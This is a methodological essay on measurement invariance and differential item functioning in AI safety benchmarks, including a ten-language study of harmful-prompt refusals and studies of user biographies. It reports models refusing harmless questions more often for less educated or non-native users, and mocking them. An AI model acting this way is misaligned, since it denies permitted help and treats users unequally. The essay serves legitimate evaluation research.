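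In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compared loadings between people and GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality test 100 times, keeping its earlier answers in the conversation. One item, meant to reflect open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on that trait was .60 in a sample of 470 people and .25 in GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that the trait explains 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% in GPT-4's. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item can't measure GPT-4's personality, whether because the item works differently or because open-mindedness is not a meaningful trait for a language model.

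The example is good evidence against carrying over the human scoring, but it isn't a formal test of metric invariance. The study extracted the components separately from the human and GPT-4 answers and named each GPT-4 component after the trait whose items loaded on it most. The component named open-mindedness may therefore be something else in GPT-4, which would be a configural failure. The sample was also small. The analysis had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 answered each the same way every time, which left 42 items and 100 runs. Cipriani and colleagues cite a common guideline of ten respondents per item.

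A more serious problem is that the human loading describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 loading describes differences between runs of one model, which arise largely from random sampling. An item could have a low loading across runs and still distinguish well between models. Checking this would require answers from many models.

### Why benchmarks need a different approach

The fit cutoffs come from simulations of continuous, normally distributed scores, with many more respondents than items. Safety benchmarks usually have pass-or-fail items, and the straight-line equation can predict impossible pass rates for these. For example, it predicts a 110% pass rate at θ = 2 for an item with an average pass rate of 80% and a loading of 0.15.

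Factor analysts avoid this by assuming a hidden continuous tendency behind each answer. The respondent passes when the tendency exceeds a threshold, and scalar invariance then requires equal thresholds across contexts. However, analysts usually fit this model with a different estimation method. Xia and Yang (2019) reported that CFI and RMSEA depend on the estimation method when the data are ordered categories, so a drop of .010 in CFI may not mean the same thing as it does for continuous scores.

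The number of items is a bigger obstacle. The 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analyzed have 79,401 variances and covariances, and they had only 81 models to estimate them from. The ordinary maximum-likelihood fit isn't defined when items outnumber respondents. The guideline of ten respondents per item would require 3,980 models. Items that every model refuses add no information because the responses don't vary. Since CFI summarizes the whole test, one badly shifted item among 400 may barely affect it.

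One workaround is to add up the items in each category, such as HarmBench's seven subjects, and analyze the category scores. These scores are closer to continuous, and there are few enough of them to analyze with data from 81 models. But DIF in different items can cancel out within a category. A tester who needs results for single items should use item response theory and judge the constraints by how well the model predicts hidden answers. If separate item difficulties in each context don't improve those predictions, the tester has little evidence for preferring them.

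### Difficulty in several contexts

The two-parameter model extends to several contexts by splitting each item's difficulty into three parts:

log odds of passing = aᵢ(θₘₖ − bᵢₖ), where bᵢₖ = bᵢ + γₖ + τᵢₖ

Here θₘₖ is the trait level of model m in context k, and bᵢ is the difficulty of item i in a reference context. The context term γₖ makes every item harder or easier by the same amount. The item-by-context term τᵢₖ is the DIF, the extra shift for item i in context k. In the reference context, γ and τ are zero. If an item has a base difficulty of 0.5, and translation into Swahili adds 0.3 to every item and another 0.7 to this one, its difficulty in Swahili is 1.5.

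This version allows only uniform DIF. The review *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) presents a more general model in which the discrimination a can also vary across contexts. In that model, metric invariance means each item keeps the same a, and scalar invariance means every τ is also zero.

### A common shift has more than one explanation

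Suppose every item has a = 1 and adding a biography raises a model's chance of a safe answer from 60% to 80% on each of them. The log odds rise by 0.98 logits, from 0.41 to 1.39. At least four explanations fit the data equally well.

| Explanation | Change in θ | γ | Every τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model became more cautious | +0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| The context made all the items easier | 0 | −0.98 | 0 |
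| Both happened, in equal measure | +0.49 | −0.49 | 0 |
| Every item has DIF | 0 | 0 | −0.98 |

The reason is simple algebra. If we add any number c to every model's trait level in a context and also to γ, the two additions cancel:

(θ + c) − (b + γ + c + τ) = θ − (b + γ + τ)

Likewise, we can add c to γ and subtract it from every τ without changing the predicted probability of any answer, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

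Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, describe the same problem for two groups of people. They note that this shift is the only thing left undetermined if each item's discrimination is the same in both groups and there are at least three items and enough data, so one correct assumption per context is enough. If discriminations may vary, the analyst also has to fix the unit of the scale. Wallin and Huang show that halving every item's discrimination looks the same as halving the spread of trait levels, provided the difficulties change to match.

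A partial exception arises when items differ in discrimination. A change of c in the trait moves an item's log odds by aᵢ × c, so an item with a = 2 should move four times as far as one with a = 0.5. If both moved by exactly 0.98 logits, a change in the trait alone could not explain it. This check requires accurate discrimination estimates, which are hard to get from a few dozen models.

Dhar and colleagues, working with translated benchmarks, call matching on ability "ill-defined" across languages because the language itself changes the models' overall performance. A lower score in Telugu could mean that the models are less able in Telugu or that the Telugu test is harder. The same ambiguity arises in a safety benchmark if signs that the model is being tested shift every answer.

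Testers need to know why a score rose if they want to say that the model became safer, because a more lenient judge could have produced the same rise. They can predict results on similar items without knowing the reason, as long as the context and scoring stay the same.

### How a bad anchor creates false DIF

To supply the missing assumption, the analyst picks an anchor item and assumes that the context doesn't change its difficulty. This sets γ + τ = 0 for that item, so any change in how often models pass it must come from the trait.

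Wallin and Huang give an example in which the assumption is wrong. All five items have a = 1, and the trait doesn't differ between the two groups. Three items are invariant, and the other two are easier in the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. The table gives the results under the correct anchors, under a bad anchor, and under the assumption that the shifts average zero. Positive numbers mean an item looks easier in the second group.

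| | Items 1–3 as anchors | Item 5 as the anchor | Average shift set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.28 |
| Item 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.32 |
| Item 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Trait difference | 0 | 0.8 | 0.28 |

With item 5 as the anchor, the worst item looks perfect, the three sound items look faulty, and the second group appears to have a higher trait level. All three columns predict the same answers, so no measure of fit can reveal the mistake. Using several anchors gives some protection, because if one is bad, no single change in the trait can account for all of them, and the fit gets worse.

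### Choosing the anchors

To find out which items are invariant, the analyst has to test them for DIF, but those tests rely on anchors, which are items already assumed to be invariant. Purification doesn't fully solve this problem because, as Wallin and Huang warn, the set of anchors can stop changing and still be wrong.

Suppose a biography makes six of ten items 1 logit easier and doesn't affect the other four or the trait. An analyst who starts with all ten as anchors attributes the average shift of 0.6 logits to the trait. Relative to this average, the six changed items look 0.4 logits easier and the four unchanged ones look 0.6 logits harder. The four have the larger apparent shifts, so the procedure may remove them first. If it does, the remaining six all show the same shift, and the analyst concludes that the trait rose by 1 logit and that the four removed items became harder.

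The simplest choice of anchors is every item except the one under test. Woods (2009) suggested running these tests first, then keeping the 10% to 20% of items with the smallest test statistics as anchors, which would be 40 to 80 items in a 400-item benchmark. Both methods assume that the most typical items measure the trait properly.

Thissen prefers a designated anchor, which researchers choose in advance for substantive reasons to expect no DIF. He points out that purely statistical methods treat some kind of average difference between the groups as the trait difference, but even an entire test can be biased. He also describes a compromise that other researchers used to compare English and Mandarin versions of clinical questionnaires. An expert panel, which had seen the first DIF results, picked the item that best represented the trait. The researchers tested the other items against it,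 added those without DIF to the anchor set and repeated the process. Only one or two of nine or eleven items had DIF on some scales, but almost all did on others, which suggested that the traits those scales measured did not exist in the same form in both cultures.

Similarly, if a safety test adds a biography that identifies the user as a nurse, requests about burglary are better candidates for anchors than requests about medicines. Very blatant requests provide little information. An item that models refuse 98% of the time provides about one-thirteenth as much information about a shift as an equally discriminating item that they refuse half the time.

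Using more anchors makes the estimate of the change in the trait more precise, and any error in that estimate affects the DIF estimate for every other item. If one anchor gives a standard error of 0.4 logits, 16 similar anchors with independent errors would reduce it to 0.1. But a larger set is also more likely to include an item that itself has DIF.

Anchors also have to reflect the trait. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) compared Black and White Americans on four survey questions about raising children and took its anchors from questions on other topics, such as how much people enjoy complex thinking. Responses to an item with almost no connection to the trait will stay the same whether or not the trait changes, so they can't show that the trait has stayed the same.

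Another weakness was that the anchors' thresholds differed significantly between the two groups in three of the four surveys. Zheng argues that anchors need only equal loadings, but equal loadings leave the common shift undetermined. Zheng's simulation is more convincing. With four sound anchors, four items with DIF and a true group difference of 0.2, the anchored model estimated the difference more accurately than a raw score did. However, the simulation assumed that the analyst already knew which items were sound.

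### Partial invariance and alignment

If some items fail the scalar test, the analyst can let their parameters vary across contexts and keep the others equal. This *partial invariance* still allows a comparison of average trait levels, as long as the items held equal are invariant. One invariant item is enough in theory, but the data can't confirm that a single item is invariant. Chen and colleagues point out that the right shift in average trait level can make any one item look invariant, so the pattern is informative only if at least two items agree.

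With dozens of contexts, searching for anchors in each pair becomes impractical. The *alignment method*, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, starts from the configural model and adjusts the average and spread of the trait in each context to favor a few large differences in item parameters across contexts over many small ones. The analyst doesn't need to choose anchors, but the method assumes that most items are close to invariant.

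Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, applied alignment to a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. Metric invariance held for the 12-item questionnaire, but scalar invariance did not. A partial-invariance model failed to converge, and alignment worked for only two of the four factors, benevolence and openness. Ranking the countries and regions by their aligned scores on these two factors changed the original rank of 62 of the 68.

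The aligned scores changed the ranks of 62 countries, mostly because two factors had been dropped. Unaligned scores on the two remaining factors also moved 62 countries, by a median of three places. Alignment then moved 36 countries, with a median change of one place and a maximum of 11. A tester who applies alignment to a benchmark should likewise compare results before and after alignment on the same items.

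### Priors that shrink item effects

A benchmark with 300 items and ten contexts has 2,700 item-by-context terms to estimate. Unless each cell has many answers, most of these estimates will be noisy. A Bayesian analyst can give each τ a prior centered on zero, which pulls noisy estimates toward no DIF. Under *approximate invariance*, the prior is a narrow normal distribution, which allows every item to shift a little between contexts.

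The width of the prior can determine the result. Suppose an item appears to shift by 0.8 logits with a standard error of 0.4. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 shrinks the estimate to 0.16 logits, while one with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks it only to 0.69. The analyst should therefore report results under several widths.

A normal prior penalizes squared shifts, so it favors many small shifts over a few large ones. The *lasso*, a common alternative, penalizes absolute shifts and can set many of them to exactly zero. The two penalties can also lead to different estimates of the trait difference. In Wallin and Huang's five-item example, a normal prior favors treating the average shift of 0.28 as the trait difference, which creates false DIF in the sound items. The lasso favors the correct answer because the absolute shifts add up to 1.4 with the correct anchors, compared with 1.68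 when the average shift is set to zero and 2.6 when item 5 is the anchor.

When all items have equal discrimination, minimizing absolute shifts means using the median item as the standard. Chen and colleagues prove that this recovers the true shifts if more than half of the items have no DIF. It can also work with fewer if the shifts run in both directions. For example, the median shift is still zero with four unchanged items, three easier ones and three harder ones, but not with four unchanged items and six easier ones. If discriminations differ, more discriminating items get more weight.

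The methods can disagree even in a large sample. Thissen compared them on a 76-word spelling test that 1,000 American students had taken. A likelihood-ratio test with all the other words as anchors flagged 18 words as unusually easy for men or for women. Four methods, including the lasso, agreed on 11 words. These included "grenade" and "shrapnel", which were relatively easy for men, and "velveteen" and "opal", relatively easy for women. The lasso flagged 14 of the likelihood-ratio test's 18 words and nine others.

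In a study of harmful prompts in ten languages, Zhang and colleagues combined anchor items with a horseshoe prior. This prior pulls most item effects close to zero but leaves large ones almost unchanged.

Whatever the method, using the same answers to choose the anchors and compute the p-values risks overconfidence. Ordinary confidence intervals assume the anchors were known in advance, so they are usually too narrow. Refitting the model without the penalty removes some of the shrinkage but doesn't fix this problem. Chen and colleagues' method accounts for it by calculating the intervals under the median-type assumption. A simpler precaution is to choose the anchors using some model families and test for DIF in the others, although this leaves fewer models for each step.

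## A full analysis of harmful prompts in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues combined most of these methods in one study, so it is a useful example of the whole procedure. Their prompts come from MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests written in English and translated into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. Each of the 61 configurations of 16 base models answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 1 (step-by-step help) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the study counted scores of 4 or 5 as safe.

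### The equation term by term

In the notation used so far, the model is

log odds of a safe answer = aᵢ[(θₘ + δₘₖ) − (bᵢ + γₖ + τᵢₖ)]

Here m is the model configuration, i is the prompt and k is the language. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero in English. The last column gives invented values for one model and one prompt in Swahili.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
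| aᵢ | Discrimination of the prompt, the same in every language | 2 |
| θₘ | Safety of the model in English | 1.2 |
| δₘₖ | Change in the model's safety in language k | −0.2 |
| bᵢ | Difficulty of the prompt in English | 0 |
| γₖ | Extra difficulty of every prompt in language k | 0.1 |
| τᵢₖ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in language k (the DIF) | 0.6 |

In English, the log odds of a safe answer are 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, or a 92% chance. In Swahili, they are 2 × (1.0 − 0.7) = 0.6, or 65%. DIF accounts for 1.2 of the 1.8-logit fall, the model's own change for 0.4, and the language's general difficulty for 0.2.

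The split between the last two is partly arbitrary, and anchors don't fix this because they restrict only τ. The average δ outside English was −0.26, which could mean either that the models were less safe in other languages or that the prompts were harder. Differences in δ between models in the same language don't have this problem.

The equation allows only uniform DIF. It also can't represent a prompt that becomes harder in Swahili for one developer's models but not for another's, because τᵢₖ is the same for all models.

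### How sound were the anchors?

To choose anchors, Zhang and colleagues excluded prompts with a safe-answer rate below 5% or above 95%, which left about 158. They calculated Lord's chi-square between English and each of the other nine languages, averaged the nine values, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest averages. A narrow prior held the anchors' τ close to zero without fixing it at zero.

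The other item effects had a horseshoe prior. As *Tutorial for Bayesian Factor Models* (2026) explains for factor loadings, a global scale shrinks all the effects toward zero, and a separate scale for each effect can offset that shrinkage if the effect is large.

As evidence that this separated γ from τ, the study reports that the correlation between γ and each language's average τ was 0.08 with the horseshoe prior and −0.19 with a normal prior. Nine languages are too few to tell these correlations apart.

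A simulation with known DIF is more informative. It measured what share of the 40 chosen anchors really had DIF.

| Prompts with DIF | Half harder, half easier | 59% harder, 41% easier | All harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

The method worked well when shifts ran equally in both directions, but it did worse than picking anchors at random when half the prompts shifted and every shift made the prompt harder. The middle column copies the mix of shifts estimated from the real data, and in its last row about 11 of the 40 anchors are bad. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the estimates of that mix already depended on the anchors. The simulation also drew an independent trait level for each of the 61 configurations, so the simulated data held more information than the real data, which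 came from 16 base models.

The study also compared the real anchors with the other candidate prompts, using tests that match on the total score. In logistic regression, the median χ² was 20.0 for anchors and 51.8 for the others. The anchors did better, but a typical one would still fail a joint test of uniform and non-uniform DIF, for which the usual 5% cutoff is 5.99. Effect sizes are a better guide because related configurations inflate χ², and the median gain in R² was nearly the same for anchors (0.056) as for the others (0.063).

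The Mantel-Haenszel test gave no result for 32% of prompt-and-language pairs (37% among the anchors) because score bands were sparse. Where it did, the median shift was larger for anchors (1.7 logits) than for the other prompts (1.25 logits). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test's instability, but it could also result from how they chose the anchors. Lord's chi-square can be low because a shift is small or because its estimate is imprecise, so some anchors may have large but imprecisely estimated shifts. A tester can guard against this by requiring a narrow confidence interval around zero instead of a low chi-square.

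### Models that were least safe in English

The study found one dominant factor, unlike the HarmBench audit by Stewart and colleagues. After accounting for this trait, the remaining correlations averaged only 0.027 between prompts in the same harm category and 0.004 between prompts in different categories.

Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3% for the safest Claude configuration to 28.1% for the least safe Grok one. Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, although earlier work had led researchers to expect more failures in languages with little training data. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. When the study used only one configuration per base model, the count was six of 16. GPT models did often fail most in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

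The difference was large for Grok, whose models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. For the Grok configurations without reasoning, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%.

The models may have refused in Bengali because they hadn't understood the request. Another model checked Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension and found them in 4% of the Javanese answers and under 2% of the Swahili, Bengali and English ones. With these answers excluded, the failure rate was 22.3% in English and 16.1% in Javanese, the closest to English of the other three languages. However, the checking model was told to count every refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so the check would miss a model that recognized one alarming word and refused without understanding the rest.

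Zhang and colleagues then repeated the analysis on XSafety, with one answer per prompt. Again 22 configurations were least safe in English, this time out of 53, and they treat this as confirmation. The models differed, though, with eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more from GPT. The reversal therefore isn't limited to MultiJail, but which models show it seems to depend on the prompts. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) found a similarly mixed pattern in agents. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. The δ term is useful because a single correction for each language would hide these differences.

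The study also ranked configurations by θ and by overall failure rate, and the two ranks differed by at least ten places for 43% of configurations. In the equation, θ describes a model in English, whereas the overall rate pools ten languages. Within each language, the two kinds of ranking agreed closely, with a weighted agreement above 0.90, so the difference doesn't mean that failure rates are misleading.

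### One prompt about stealing a car

The largest item effects seemed to concern concrete, physical harms. Among the 100 prompt-and-language pairs with the highest τ, those about theft averaged 4.02 and those about weapons 2.70, compared with 2.17 for discrimination. Zhang and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that physical concepts transfer less well between languages inside a model.

The result for theft depends mostly on one prompt, which asks how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. It accounts for seven of the 15 highest values, from 5.03 in Italian to 8.56 in Swahili, and for a lower value of 2.41 in Chinese. Without these eight, the average for the ten remaining theft pairs is about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. The weapons result depends less on any one prompt, since its highest values come from different prompts, including one about anthrax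 and one about household poisons. But averages within the top 100 show only how large the values were in the most extreme cases. Testing whether weapons prompts shift more often would require comparing all the prompts in each category.

The English version may explain why one prompt shifted in at least eight of nine languages. "Hot-wire" is an unmistakable term for stealing a car, and a translation may need a vaguer phrase. Every shift is measured from English, so if models refuse the English wording unusually often, the prompt looks harder in every other language. This may also have affected other prompts, since all nine languages shared the strongest pattern in the item effects about equally.

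Comparing a prompt's difficulty in each language with its average across all ten, instead of with English, would make such cases easier to spot. Suppose a prompt is 5 units harder in each of the other nine languages than in English. Compared with its average, it is only 0.5 units harder in each of those nine and 4.5 units easier in English, so the tester would look at the English wording first.

Zhang and colleagues refitted their model with each of the other nine languages as the reference. Between 19 and 22 configurations were still least safe in English. The lists of the 100 highest item effects overlapped moderately, with an average Jaccard index (entries on both lists divided by entries on either) of 0.38. Two lists shared about 55 entries, compared with the three or four expected by chance. Some turnover is unavoidable, because the new reference language drops out of the list and English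 enters it. But every refit used the same 40 anchors, which the researchers had chosen by comparison with English, so the test doesn't fully remove the influence of using English as the original reference.

### How much did translation matter?

Automated measures of translation quality had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, explaining about 1% of its variance. Native speakers also rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Six of these 40 had item effects among the 50 most extreme, compared with about two expected by chance.

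These findings are compatible, because a few serious translation errors can cause some of the worst outliers without affecting the overall correlation much. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and "sell drugs to kids" became a question about selling medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. These are different items from the English ones, so the tester should retranslate or drop them before drawing any conclusion about safety in those languages.

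The Bengali question about the car also raises a problem with scoring. Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, yet the judge counted only 43% of the answers as safe. Only the answers themselves could show whether the models guessed the original meaning and helped with theft or the judge marked harmless answers as unsafe.

The 1% figure may understate the role of translation because the automated measures were weak. Their average correlation with native speakers' ratings was 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. The speakers' ratings also had almost no correlation with τ, but no native speaker rated Javanese or Swahili. In those two languages, 44% and 34% of prompts had an extra difficulty greater than the language's general shift, compared with 17% to 27% in the others. Still, translation can't be the whole explanation, because the Thai version of the car prompt had a τ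 of 7.92 and was not among the six severe mistranslations.

Native speakers looked for cultural or conceptual gaps in 30 prompts with perfect translation ratings and extreme effects, and found them in 12. One prompt asked for an American Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. The speakers did not examine a matching set of prompts with small effects, so it's unclear whether 12 out of 30 is unusual.

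Language can also affect the judge's ratings. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a case where Gemini 2.5 Flash rated an estimate of someone's credit score safe in English but unsafe in Hindi translation. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. In the ten-language study, GPT-5.2 agreed fairly well with the human evaluators, with a kappa of 0.80 to 0.83. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports about 0.64 for GPT-4o in South Asian languages, although its judge chose among four labels, which makes agreement harder. Among the ten languages, judges disagreed most often in Javanese, on 16% of answers compared with 7% in Italian. Javanese also had the largest average item effects, so its results most need checking by Javanese speakers.

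### Reliability and prediction

When Zhang and colleagues computed estimates separately from each half of the data, the two sets correlated at 0.995 for θ, 0.985 for b and 0.904 for τ. When they changed the random seed, 90 of the 100 highest item effects stayed in the top 100. Ten answers per prompt are evidently enough to reproduce the estimates. The estimates could still be wrong, because a mistranslated prompt gives the same misleading result in both halves.

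Predicting hidden answers is a harder test. The study measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer had a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The simplest strong baseline was a lookup table of the average pass rate for each prompt in each language.

| Hidden answers | Full model | Model without τ | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
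| A random fifth | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| One whole language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| One whole model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

The random test is fairly easy because other configurations of the same base model had usually answered the same prompt in the same language, and those answers stayed visible.

The win for unseen languages is real, but it isn't evidence about DIF, because removing τ made no difference. Nobody can estimate the hidden language's item effects without data from it. The lookup table also lacked that data, so it scored 0.5. A fairer baseline would have combined each prompt's average in the other nine languages with each model's average, but the study didn't include one.

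The lookup table predicted best for an unseen model family. The full model lost most of its advantage because it had no answers from which to estimate the new models' trait levels. A tester could first give a new model a few dozen prompts and then predict its answers to the rest.

This last test also provides the best evidence for the item effects. When each of the five families was hidden in turn, including τ improved prediction for that family, by 0.027 on average. At least some of the shifts therefore apply to models from developers whose models were not used to estimate them.

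### Translated mathematics and general knowledge

Dhar and colleagues had a cleaner test of how translation affects test items, because mathematics problems have known answers and safety scores depend on a judge. They gave 102 open models 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages and gave 103 models 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. To put each language on the same scale as English, they anchored the scales on the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages.

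Their DIF rates, 48.3% for arithmetic and 31.8% for general knowledge, exclude the anchors. If none of the anchors had DIF, about 36% of all 250 arithmetic items would have it. Swahili also raised the general knowledge average considerably, with DIF in 69% of its tested items, compared with 21% to 27% in the other five languages.

For comparison, *Task Engagement in Matrix Reasoning Performance* used Lord's chi-square on 80 visual puzzles given to people in China and the United Kingdom, and flagged seven. These puzzles contain little or no language to translate. The cutoffs and samples differ too much to compare the results closely, but translation probably affects more items than a difference in country alone.

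Science and technology questions had the most DIF of any subject in the knowledge test, at 45%, compared with 24% for the humanities, even though difficulty rankings agreed better across languages in the science subjects. This could happen if science questions vary widely in difficulty, since even a large shift may then leave the ranking mostly intact. A tester who checks only whether two languages rank the items similarly could miss much of the DIF.

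Discrimination agreed much less across languages than difficulty did. To see whether small samples were the reason, Dhar and colleagues split the models into halves within each language. For the arithmetic items, the estimates from the two halves correlated at 0.61. The correlation between languages was only 0.10, which suggests that translation changes how well an item distinguishes between models.

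That is a problem for the ten-language safety study, whose equation assumes that each prompt's discrimination is the same in every language. The study's logistic regressions flagged non-uniform DIF in an average of 5.6 of nine languages for ordinary prompts and 3.0 for anchors. Related configurations probably inflate these counts, and small models doing arithmetic may behave differently from large ones refusing requests. But an analyst should at least fit a version in which discrimination varies by language and compare its predictions with those of the original.

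### From languages to other contexts

The equation works for any context that a tester can add to the same prompts. If k stands for a user biography instead of a language, δ is how much that biography changes a model's caution, and τ is the extra change for a particular request. The Grok and GPT results are a reason to give each model its own δ, since a biography may also make some models more cautious and others less so.

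A prompt without a biography is the natural reference, but it can cause the same problem as English did. If a request gets unusual answers without a biography, every biography will appear to change the answers. Including several biographies and measuring each from their average shows when this happens.

The effects are unlikely to be the same size when the added context is a biography, a system prompt or a sign that the model is being tested, because these leave the request itself unchanged.

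Future studies can also include more independent models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per prompt from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. With 192 models, this design takes 192 answers per prompt in each context, compared with 610 from 16 models in the ten-language study. A single answer is a noisier measure of how a model responds to a prompt in a given context. But for deciding whether an item shifts across models in general, it is usually better to collect answers from more models than to collect more answers from the same 16.

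## Testing whether items change with the user the model infers

Unlike translating a prompt, adding a biography of the user leaves the wording of the request unchanged, so differences between users are easier to interpret than differences between languages. But researchers have introduced users into prompts in three ways, and one of them reveals little about how a model treats the person it is talking to.

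### Stating a user, implying a user and playing a persona

| Manipulation | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stating who the user is | "I'm a nurse", or a stored note with the same information | How the model treats a user it has been told about |
| Implying who the user is | A dialect, a name, or earlier questions about hospital shifts | How the model treats a user it has to infer |
| Giving the model a persona | "You are a nurse. Answer this question." | How the model plays a nurse |

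Prompts that only imply who the user is test inference directly. Prompts that state who the user is matter for products that store facts about people, and for anyone who mentions their job or age in a message. Persona prompts don't provide evidence about either case, although papers on all three often cite one another as evidence about "personas".

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) assigned 15 personas to 16 open models and asked them to classify texts. The models wrongly refused 1.4% of logical inference tasks, 5.6% of politeness ratings and 14.7% of offensiveness ratings. Rates also differed by persona, from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person. They differed far more by model, from 0% to 87% on the offensiveness task. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas. Models sometimes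 refused the role itself, on the grounds that an AI has no personal opinions, a reason that doesn't apply when a Black user asks for the same rating.

### Users who say who they are

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) put short user biographies before 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. The three models tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) came out in 2023 and 2024, so the results may not apply to current models.

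Claude refused 3.6% of the questions when it was given no user biography and almost 11% when the biography described a less educated user who was not a native English speaker. That is a rise of about 1.2 logits on questions that were harmless for everyone. GPT-4 and Llama did not refuse these users more often, but both answered fewer of the misconception questions correctly for them. The questions Claude refused to answer for less educated users from Iran or Russia included some about nuclear power, anatomy, weapons and drugs.

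When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users. Some responses imitated broken English, and one included a stage direction about speaking that way. Claude may sometimes have read the biography as a description of a character to play. If so, the biography was partly a persona prompt and changed the task.

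In the agent study described earlier, Yildirim also tested a biography that disclosed a mental health condition. The disclosure often shifted results further in the same direction as the bland biography had, but the additional effects were modest, and some were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, measured emotional understanding instead of safety, but their design is the closest to what a DIF test requires. They gave 15 models a validated multiple-choice test about how people in short scenarios would feel. The system prompt contained either no user profile or one of 30 profiles, each in a socially advantaged and a disadvantaged version. Nine annotators first flagged questions whose right answer might reasonably depend on the user, and the study dropped the nine questions, out of 42, that at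 least 20% of annotators flagged. On the other 33, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 91% without a profile to 80% with an advantaged one and 77% with a disadvantaged one, so most of the drop came from having any profile.

### Users the model has to infer

A tester can hint at a user's identity without changing anything else by using the method in Yan, Wu and Le (2026), *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote five-turn conversations for 50 scenarios. Each user turn contained one hint, such as a food or a hobby, and a matched version replaced the hints with neutral details. Another version stated the user's race, gender or age, so testers can directly compare the effects of stating and implying identity.

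Tests can give different results depending on how they convey the user's identity to the model. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed the same kinds of user to seven models in six ways. For each type of cue, they tested for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, making 24 comparisons. When users stated their group in the message, 20 comparisons showed a significant difference, compared with nine for conversation histories written by real people and one for names in the system prompt. A tester who relied on stated identities would have overestimated how much these models respond to a user's age, gender or race in ordinary conversation.

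Even the nine differences are uncertain, because each group had only five conversations and Weeber and colleagues did not control the topics. The significance tests treated each response as a separate observation, so a few unusual conversations could make a whole group look different. A study of implied users needs many conversations per group, just as a study of models needs models from many developers.

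*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) also examined which questions got different answers. It used about 14,000 requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and measured how far each cue shifted the answers of GPT-5.2 and two small open models from those given without a cue. When the type of cue was the same, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98. The shifts for a single group correlated at only about 0.66 across different types of cue. A correlation ignores any shift common to all the questions, so these figures come close to describing item effects.

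The correlation of 0.98 is probably too high, because both shifts are measured from the same answer without a cue. That answer is noisy, since the study ran GPT-5.2 only once and the other models three times, whereas the results for names are averages over about 100 names per group. Even if names had no effect, the correlation would be about 0.99. Shared noise can't as easily explain why different cues agree less, so the form of the cue does seem to affect which answers change. Collecting a separate set of answers without a cue for each comparison would remove the shared noise.

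A model may also recognize a particular person. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the names, e-mail addresses and occupations of 280 users, 70 of them well-known figures in AI. Every user sent the same 100 or so borderline requests, and a judge scored the answers without seeing who the user was. Claude refused the famous AI figures about as often as ordinary users, but its suspicion varied between individuals, which a test that scored only outright refusals would have missed. It was suspicious of Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, 7.3 percentage points less often than average, and of the linguist Emily Bender 14 points more often.

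Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that a model's inference about the user's intent causally influences whether it refuses. They also trained simple classifiers to read user attributes from three models' internal activity. Classifiers trained on stated attributes scored 0.98 or higher on new examples of the same kind, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. This gap is another reason to test implied users separately from stated ones.

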